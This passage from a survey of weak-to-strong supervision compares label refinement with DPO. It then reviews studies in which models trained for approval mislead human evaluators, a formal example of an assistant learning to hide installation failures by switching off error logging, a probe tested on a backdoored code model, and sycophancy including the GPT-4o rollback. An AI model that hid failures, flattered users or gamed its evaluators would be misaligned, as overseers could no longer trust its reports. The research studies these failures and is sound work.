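Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, gave the weak supervisor a larger role, in which it supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. They tested four combinations of task and model:

- GSM8K, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B
- GSM8K, with Mistral 7B supervising Llama 3 70B
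- BIRD, in which a model writes database queries in SQL, with Gemma 2B supervising Llama 3 70B
- SaferPaca, a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B

For each one, the researchers trained two versions of the small model on half of the data. One learned to write answers. The other learned to judge answers by training on pairs, each with a reference answer and a worse answer from a partly trained version of the first. This judge may have learned to recognise the style of the reference answers as well as their correctness, but it later had to choose between two answers by the student, neither of which was a reference answer.

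The student first imitated the small model's answers to the other half. In all four settings it did better than the small model but fell well short of the same student finetuned on correct answers, so preference training had plenty of room to help.

In each round of DPO, the student wrote six answers to each question, and the researchers arranged them into three pairs. The weak judge labelled the pairs, and the student trained on the 15% of labels in which the judge was most confident. Discarding the rest was important; in the smaller GSM8K setting, accuracy after one round was 36% with this selection and 32% without it. Even with the selection, DPO improved little or not at all on imitation in any of the four settings, and sometimes made the student worse.

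### The penalty dilemma

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton described how a policy's true quality first rises and then falls as training optimises it further for a learned reward.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran four rounds of DPO in the smaller GSM8K setting with values of β from 0.01 to 10. β sets the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The comparisons came from the weak judge, a perfect judge that checked answers against the known solution, or an equal mixture of the two. With the perfect judge, a weaker penalty consistently gave better results. With the weak judge, a weak penalty made the student worse than it had been after imitation, and only a narrow range of fairly large values of β improved it.

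An example with invented numbers shows why a strong penalty is not a satisfactory answer. Suppose that, after imitation, a student gives the correct answer to a question 10% of the time and its teacher's mistake 89.9% of the time. In the remaining 0.1% it gives some other flawed answer. A perfect judge scores the correct answer 1 and the other two 0. A weak judge does the same, except that the rare flawed answer impresses it and gets a 2. Under the formula for the best policy, the student gives the correct answer this often:

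| β | Perfect judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 62% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 0.5% |

At a β of 1 or more, the weak judge does no noticeable harm, but the student still repeats its teacher's mistake most of the time. Removing that mistake requires a large change in the student's probabilities, and weakening the penalty to allow that change also makes the rare answer more likely. At a β of 0.1, the student gives the rare answer 99.5% of the time. A β of around 0.3 works well here, but if the judge scored the rare answer 3 instead of 2, no β would bring the student above about 36%.

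In the experiment, students that moved further from their starting point gained more when the judge was perfect. With the weak judge, a weak penalty for moving away led to overoptimisation, and a strong one kept the student close to the errors it had imitated.

DPO can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the judge, for example when the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fall. That is unlikely to be the main problem here, because weak penalties were harmless when the labels were correct.

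Replacing the weak judge with the perfect judge helps to separate the effect of bad comparisons from that of bad demonstrations. With the perfect judge, DPO did improve the student that had imitated the small model, but by no more than about a tenth of its starting accuracy. DPO was more effective when the judge was perfect and the student had imitated only correct demonstrations. The imitated errors therefore limited how much DPO could improve the student, and the weak judge's unreliable comparisons removed most of the remaining improvement.

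### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

If preference training can't undo imitated errors safely, a developer could use the same comparisons to correct the demonstrations and then repeat the imitation. Ye and colleagues call this iterative label refinement (ILR). Each round has six steps:

1. Split the current demonstrations into two halves at random.
2. Finetune one copy of the base model on each half.
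3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on. These answers are the proposals.
4. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each proposal with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstration where the supervisor prefers the proposal, but change no more than 15% of the dataset in a round. If the supervisor accepts more than that, use the proposals it is most confident about.
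6. Finetune a new student on the whole revised dataset, starting again from the base model.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the answers it trained on, including the mistakes. On questions from the other half, it has to rely on what it has learned more generally, and its answers tend to be more accurate than its training data. In the experiments with small models as supervisors, the researchers also skipped proposals that were too similar to the existing demonstration, such as those with the same final answer in GSM8K.

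The researchers argue that the data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. More exactly, suppose a proposal is right and the existing answer wrong on n₁ questions, and the reverse holds on n₂ questions. A supervisor who picks the right answer with probability a changes the number of correct demonstrations by

a·n₁ − (1 − a)·n₂

if there is no cap on replacements. This is positive when a is greater than n₂ / (n₁ + n₂), which is one half if n₁ and n₂ are equal. With n₁ at 120, n₂ at 80 and a at 0.6, the dataset gains 72 correct answers and loses 32. The calculation assumes that the supervisor is equally reliable on every question. In practice the cap favours proposals about which the supervisor is confident, which helps only if its confident choices are more often right.

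Every student starts from the base model, so there is no penalty for moving away from an earlier student. After one round, the new student was much further from the original finetuned student than the DPO-trained one was. Ye and colleagues say the method still avoids overoptimisation because each student learns from the revised data without inheriting the previous student's errors. The way the method uses comparisons probably helps too. A wrong comparison puts one bad answer into the dataset, and imitation copies such answers roughly as often as they occur, whereas DPO can turn a small preference for a bad answer into near-certainty.

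### Results against DPO and five variants

Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, but the gains were modest. The charted scores for both methods, over all rounds, lie within a band of roughly four points for the smaller GSM8K setting, six for the larger one, and eight for each of the other two tasks. An appendix gives exact accuracies for the smaller GSM8K setting, where the student solved about 36% of the problems before the first round. It also includes several attempts to repair DPO:

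| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with answers from two students trained on separate halves | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| DPO on pairs of a student's answer and a demonstration | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
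| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, so it doesn't reward widening the margin indefinitely. None of the variants stopped the decline, although conservative DPO slowed it. Robust DPO ended slightly below ordinary DPO. Conservative and robust DPO correct for randomly flipped preference labels, and Ye and colleagues suggest that they help little here because the weak model's errors are systematic.

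The methods in the second and third rows use parts of label refinement. Their results show that neither the split into halves nor the comparison with existing demonstrations is enough when the final training uses DPO.

The comparisons were also necessary. When the researchers replaced 15% of the demonstrations with proposals in each round without consulting the judge, performance fell in all four settings. This is surprising if the proposals are more accurate than the demonstrations, because even random replacement should then improve the data. The researchers suggest model collapse as the cause, in which quality can fall when models train repeatedly on unfiltered output from other models.

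With the perfect judge, the demonstrations became about as accurate as a student trained on correct answers, or more accurate. Label refinement also improved the student more than DPO did with the same number of comparisons. Its advantage therefore extends beyond bad judges to cases where the judge is good and the demonstrations are poor.

The size of the cap made little difference within limits, but replacing at most 5% per round was too slow, and caps of 20% or 30% made progress less steady.

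### Hurried people as supervisors

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people in place of the small model. They recruited online workers and made them unreliable by limiting their time. The workers wrote 1,000 answers to instructions from the Alpaca dataset, spending one to two minutes on each, and Llama 3 70B was trained to imitate these answers. Workers then made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, with 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers against reference answers.

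One worker, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped wood. The model described the machine-learning method, and the person comparing the two answers preferred the model's. For more than 20% of the questions, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. Each round could change at most 10% of the 1,000 demonstrations, so two rounds could change at most 200.

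Label refinement again improved the student more than DPO did. DPO improved the student slowly with a strong penalty, while with a weak one the student improved quickly in the first round and then stalled. These comparisons were good enough for DPO to help somewhat, unlike the weak model's. The researchers note that the results most resemble their simulations with bad demonstrations and a good judge, and conclude that comparing Alpaca answers is fairly easy even in a hurry.

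Part of the gain may also come from longer answers. The workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's to the same instructions, and language-model judges tend to favour longer ones. Replacing a short answer with a longer one could therefore raise the score even where the short answer was correct. The study does not report a comparison that corrects for length.

Time pressure is also a limited stand-in for lack of knowledge, because it is more likely to cause slips and omissions than systematic errors. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tests on harder tasks, such as competition mathematics. They also caution that they studied only DPO. Training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning might give different results.

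### Why DPO helped in one study and not the other

Model size doesn't explain the conflict. Both groups had Mistral 7B supervise a 70-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K, and both students solved roughly two thirds of the test problems after imitation. DPO then added 2.6 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment and little or nothing in Ye and colleagues'. One student was Llama 2 and the other Llama 3, and finetuning on GSM8K seems to be less useful for Llama 3 in general. But DPO also failed to help Mistral 7B, so the Llama version can't account for the whole difference.

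The more important difference is who decided which answer was better. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the weak model decided, and training pushed the student towards whatever that model overrated. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, the strong student decided by majority vote. The weak model only contributed solutions, many of which were wrong and therefore useful as rejected answers.

The student could do this because about 90% of the GSM8K answers it imitated in the first stage were correct, which made its votes fairly reliable. Ye and colleagues' student imitated every demonstration, right or wrong, and needed larger changes afterwards. It also went through several rounds of DPO on new answers, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the judge, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs once on a fixed set of pairs.

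Two of the smaller experiments support this account. DPO did not help when the student's vote labelled pairs made only of its own answers, or when the weak judge compared the student's answers with the weak demonstrations. The successful version combined the weak model's answers with the student's labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments came from different groups using different models. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would give both methods the same student and the same pairs and change only the source of the labels.

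The ranking of the two models may also have contributed. Whenever the student's majority disagreed with the teacher, the preferred solution came from the larger model and the rejected one from the smaller model. The DPO gains from weak pairs ordered by model size suggest that some of this improvement would have occurred without any vote. DPO also helped most with Gemma, the weakest teacher on GSM8K, which is consistent with this explanation, although Gemma's student also had the most room to improve.

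The two papers nearly agree on MATH, where the filter failed, most of the imitated answers were wrong, the student's votes were poor, and DPO lowered accuracy. The conflicting results therefore depend mainly on whether the labels were good enough for DPO. ORPO made small gains on MATH, so a different preference method might tolerate worse labels.

Each approach leaves some errors in place. A majority vote removes random mistakes. If a student solves a problem correctly 70% of the time, at least six of its ten solutions will be right in 85% of cases, and at least six will be wrong in only 5%. But if it makes the same mistake 70% of the time, that mistake will get at least six of the ten votes in 85% of cases, and preference training will then make it more frequent. Similarly, in label refinement, a supervisor that is confidently wrong about a kind of question will keep bad demonstrations of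 that kind and replace good ones.

The agreement filter also depends on the kind of question. It works on word problems because there are many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong rarely give the same one. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, two wrong models always agree. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 54% of the questions, and 22% of those shared answers are wrong. That percentage is higher if the two models have learned the same misconception.

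For eliciting latent knowledge, the most valuable questions are those that the student can answer and the teacher can't. The agreement filter removes most of them from the first stage because the two models disagree. The second stage brings some back, with the student's answer as the chosen answer. The method therefore favours the student's answer over the teacher's judgement, which is what a developer would want if the student reports what it knows. If the student is a human simulator, however, all ten of its answers could agree that the diamond is safe, and the vote would reinforce the false report.

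### Critiques instead of verdicts

A more recent preprint, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026), uses the weak model's advice instead of its verdict. A strong model writes an answer, the weak model criticises it, and the strong model revises the answer. The critic might only point out that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking. The hope is that a supervisor can give useful advice like this without being able to solve the problem or recognise the right answer.

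With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The experiment had no control in which Phi-4 revised its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to keep the benefit without the critic. For each critique that passed a filter, the model learned to produce the probabilities it would have given after reading the critique. Phi-4's average on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at best. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions after six passes through the data, but fell to 39.3% after ten.

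The filter keeps a critique only if the critique is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Using it therefore requires checking the answers, which a weak supervisor of a stronger model often can't do. The preprint doesn't compare the training method with DPO or label refinement. Misleading critiques also remain a risk. In one test on GPQA Diamond, the strong model was slightly less likely to find a correct answer in sixteen attempts with the worst critiques than with none.

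## When human evaluators prefer convincing answers to correct ones

Most of the experiments so far used a small model in place of a human supervisor, and the hurried workers in Ye and colleagues' study compared fairly easy answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people harder answers to judge. They measured how often these people were wrong before and after the model was trained for approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

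### Training for the approval of hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, QuALITY, one model received a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, another model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test; problems had 34 tests on average. Both models had about seven billion parameters and had first been trained to imitate good answers.

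The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing the full set of tests and 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

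Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about stories. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The first column of results below gives the change in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

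| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

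Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and these gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

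Only the general reward model learned from comparisons. The other two rewards came from judgments of single answers and from tests, so the study mainly measures what happens when a reward covers only part of what people care about, whatever form the feedback takes.

### A dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training code may explain much of this result. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The code gave the reward models none of the story text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

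The model's accuracy was therefore close to the 50% expected from guessing, both before and after training. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models learned to give the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They gave the full story to both the student and the reward model, and had the student reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. The older model or its way of answering may therefore also have contributed to the original result.

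Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. Even if they had, the model could mislead people less often overall than before training, because fewer of its answers were wrong. If people accepted 70% of the wrong answers, as in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer to about 20% of questions, compared with 24% before training, with 51% of answers wrong and people accepting 47% of those.

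A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that training software commonly shortens long inputs, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They maintain that nobody intended the model to mislead, but accept that what counts as intending this is debatable. The analogy with hurried people is imperfect, because the evaluators in the study could search the story for three minutes.

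For latent knowledge, the shortened stories matter more than the argument about intent. The student could not have known the right answer to most questions, so it can't have learned to conceal those answers. The reading experiment shows that a reward computed without access to the facts can make a model's guesses more persuasive to people who do have access.

The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, though they did not retrain the programming model.

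### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the problem mathematically. An AI system acts, and its actions lead to a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only an observation of them, o(s), such as a log file or a camera image, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The evaluator then judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief:

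G_obs(s) = sum over all sequences s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

- G(s′) is the true total reward of a sequence.
- B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability the evaluator gives to s′ after seeing the observation.
- G_obs(s) is how good the sequence looks to the evaluator.

If the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of the true reward, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. Training then selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator. The bias in the earlier result on biased supervisors is G_obs − G here, and it depends on what the evaluator can see.

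Lang and colleagues split this bias into two parts. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
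- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but earns less true reward. The system gives up something valuable to make a good impression.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the evaluator's average overestimation of it, minus the average underestimation. So if a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. The same argument covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), because DPO's implicit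 reward is also fitted to the evaluator's choices.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installing software has installed a graphics driver and can now either stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. If it tries, it can keep normal logging or switch off error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure, and the evaluator assigns probability h to the hidden failure.

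A visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, because people would rather know about a failure. Stopping is worth 0. A log with no mention of CUDA could mean either a hidden failure or stopping, so its expected score is −6h, where h is the probability of a hidden failure.

| What happened | True value | Score when h = 0.5 | Score when h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA failed and the log shows it | −5 | −5 | −5 |
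| CUDA failed and the log hides it | −6 | −3 | −5.4 |
| The assistant stopped | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |

At h = 0.5, a hidden failure looks two points better than a visible one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure in 88% of comparisons, although an evaluator who saw everything would prefer it in only 27%. Successful installations look the same with or without error messages, so training favours switching the messages off, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by three points, so if half of the attempts fail, the average overestimation error is 1.5 points.

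A more suspicious evaluator creates a different problem, overjustification. Suppose h is 0.9 and installation succeeds only one time in ten, so stopping is the best choice. The evaluator scores stopping at −5.4 because it looks like a hidden failure. An attempt with normal logging scores −5 when it fails and more when it succeeds, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, merely because the log shows that the assistant hid nothing. The switch from one problem to the other happens at h = 5/6, where hidden and visible failures look equally bad to the evaluator.

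### Recovering the true reward from known beliefs

If a developer knows the evaluator's beliefs, they can look for a true reward that explains the evaluator's choices, instead of assuming that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons then determine the total reward of every sequence up to a constant and an ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains every change to the rewards of sequences that leaves all of the evaluator's expected scores the same, and im Γ contains the totals that can come from adding up rewards for individual states. A change in both sets is a possible difference in what people want that no comparison would reveal. The true reward can be recovered, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best policy, exactly when zero is the only change in both sets.

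In the paper's second example, recovery is possible. The assistant has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and normally leaves no line in the log, failure is worth −1 and does appear in the log, and stopping is worth 0. An evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded, so they score the log 4.5. Ordinary training teaches the assistant to stop, because doing nothing scores 4.5 every time, while an attempt might fail visibly.

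A developer who knows that the evaluator's belief is 90% can correct this. They can tell from other logs that stopping is worth 0, so the whole score of 4.5 must come from the 90% chance of success, which makes success worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. If they wrongly assumed 80%, they would get 5.6, which is still close. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered reward.

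In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the error messages were on. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and gives the log a score of 6. The comparisons are consistent with success being worth 6 in both cases, but they are equally consistent with it being worth 0 with messages on and 12 with messages off. A system that inferred the second pair of values would have a reason to hide errors, even though the developer had described the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

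Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training chose the wrong action in all four. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the theory predicts that ambiguity remained. The tests used the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, neither of which a developer would have in practice.

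### Beliefs about features

Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of a few features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. The true value of a sequence and the evaluator's score are then both weighted sums:

true value of s = sum over features f of λ_f(s) · R_f

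score of observation o = sum over features f of ε_f(o) · R_f

R_f is how much the evaluator values feature f, λ_f(s) is how strongly the feature is actually present, and ε_f(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present.

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watched a video of the hand in front of the ball, believed it was holding the ball, and gave positive feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gives this video 10 points, and gives 1 point to a second video where they can see that the hand is near the ball but not holding it. The evaluator therefore values being near the ball at 1 point and grasping it at another 9. Since the hand in the first video was only near the ball, the developer should count that video as worth 1 point, not 10.

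The calculation needs both videos. If every video led the evaluator to believe that the hand was near the ball and holding it, the scores would show only that the two features are worth 10 together. Lang and Forré prove that the true value of every sequence can be recovered if each sequence's true features are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes are present in the available observations. They call a model of the evaluator complete when it leaves no ambiguity about the true values, which doesn't require the evaluator to be right about any particular video.

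However, the developer has to know what really happened, because λ appears in the formula for the true value. In a simulator, the developer can check whether the robot held the ball. For the diamond in the vault, knowing λ would mean already knowing whether the diamond was there.

Lang and Forré suggest that a large pretrained model could supply this information. Its internal features could differ from the evaluator's, as long as a linear formula could translate them into the evaluator's in a way consistent with the evaluator's beliefs. They call such a model of the evaluator a covering model. If it is also complete, it can replace the exact model. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so it is not yet known whether a developer could build such a model and check that it covers a real person's beliefs.

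### Agreement with the user

Even evaluators who see an entire answer can prefer it for a bad reason. One well-studied reason is that it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Comparisons don't remove this bias, because one answer can agree with the user while the other corrects them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models (the paper's term for reward models) preferred convincingly written sycophantic answers to correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Choosing answers that scored higher on a preference model sometimes led to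 less truthful answers.

The human evidence is limited because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the people in Sharma and colleagues' study judged answers from a model instructed to deceive them. Their choices show that people can prefer a persuasive falsehood, but not how often they would do so when judging ordinary answers.

A reward model may slightly prefer convincing wrong answers to correct ones on only a small share of questions. Even so, optimisation can make wrong answers almost certain on those questions, which are also the ones where the user most needs correcting.

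### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

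OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company acknowledged that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Users' saved memories also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

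An invented example shows how a small change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.6 points above the candid one. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply's combined score exceeds the flattering reply's by 0.4 − w. With β at 0.05 and equal starting odds, the best policy gives the candid reply 73% of the time when w is 0.35, but only 27% when w is 0.45.

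Pre-release checks didn't catch the change. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices between replies, and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the bias of the new training signal. A developer who checks a model with the same kind of feedback used to train it may mistake a learned bias for an improvement.

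In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. After a fuller investigation, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

The explanation comes from the company, which did not publish results from a version trained without the new ratings. A thumbs-up also rates a single reply rather than comparing two. Comparisons would have removed the effect of some users rating more generously than others, but probably not a shared preference for replies that agree with the user.

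### Firmly held answers in newer models

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages between pretraining and release. Among other things, they measured how often a model drops an answer it has already given when the user objects, which they call capitulation. It was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, and present in every version that had been trained further.

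When the user's objection named a different answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. When the abandoned answer was correct, the model had latent knowledge that its final reply left out.

Preference training doesn't explain all sycophancy. Yao and colleagues studied training stages that include supervised finetuning (SFT), and capitulation appeared in every version after pretraining, so imitating example conversations may be enough to produce it. They also identify a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, and note that earlier researchers had found sycophancy in pretrained models. The study measures the language models' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether current reward models prefer agreeable answers as those in 2023 did.

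In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy. They found that current research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. This perception matters for supervision because users could mark an answer down if they notice that the model is merely agreeing with them, but otherwise they will keep rewarding such answers.

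### Better information, assistance and models of the evaluator

The most direct remedy is to give evaluators more time and information. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who judged without a time limit, and Wen and colleagues' models improved when trained on actual correctness. Such judgements are expensive, so Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few of them with cheaper judgements based on partial observations.

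The CUDA example can show how many runs need a full check before hiding a failure scores worse than showing it. Suppose the evaluator sees the complete record for a randomly chosen fraction a of the runs and only the log for the rest. With h at 0.5, a hidden failure scores −6 when checked and −3 otherwise, an average of −3 − 3a. This is lower than the −5 for a visible failure only if the evaluator checks more than two thirds of the runs. If the evaluator instead scores any discovered concealment at −20, checking about 12% is enough. The system must not be able to tell which runs will be checked, and the evaluator must be able to recognize the concealment from the full record.

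A second approach is to help people judge answers. Wen and colleagues list methods such as breaking a task into parts, generating tests for a program, having a model write critiques, and having two models debate. They note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. The source of help also must not share the answer's mistakes or the evaluator's biases. A critic trained only to win approval could learn to write convincing critiques of correct answers.

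A developer could also look for warning signs inside the model, which Wen and colleagues tried by using a probe on its activations. The method separated good from bad programs almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code under certain conditions, scoring 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. On Wen and colleagues' own models, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a probe can detect an error only if the model represents it, and a model that has learned to pass simple tests may not represent that its program fails the harder ones.

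The third approach, modelling the evaluator's mistakes, requires knowledge that comparisons alone can't provide, though it doesn't require better judgements. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a person's values and way of making choices can't both be learned from their choices without further assumptions. A developer might ask evaluators what they think happened as well as which answer they prefer. But beliefs differ between people and may change as evaluators learn what the system tends to do. The developer would also need observations varied enough to remove the ambiguity, and a trusted source for what really happened.

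Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the system about things the evaluators can't see. This would bring their feedback closer to what they would give with full information, without anyone having to model their beliefs. It works only if the system answers truthfully, and training it to do so raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

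## Anthropic's chat-preference benchmark and tests on unfamiliar data

With a small model as supervisor, Burns and colleagues' reward models usually recovered about a tenth of the performance gap. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported recovering 97% of it on a similar task, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. AI agents developed the method that did so. (The same Wen led the study of evaluators who accepted convincing wrong answers.)

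The weak teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion. The teacher learns from correctly labelled pairs of chat answers, then labels new pairs for the student. The student takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that the first is better, rather than scoring each answer separately as a reward model does.

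The training pairs come from the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Half of the test data consists of other pairs from the same datasets. The other half is unfamiliar data from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models. The performance gap recovered (PGR) covers both halves.

### Four methods tuned by people

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. The simplest method trains the student on all of the teacher's labels. Another trains it only on the labels the teacher is confident in, which is a cruder form of the confidence weighting used with DPO.

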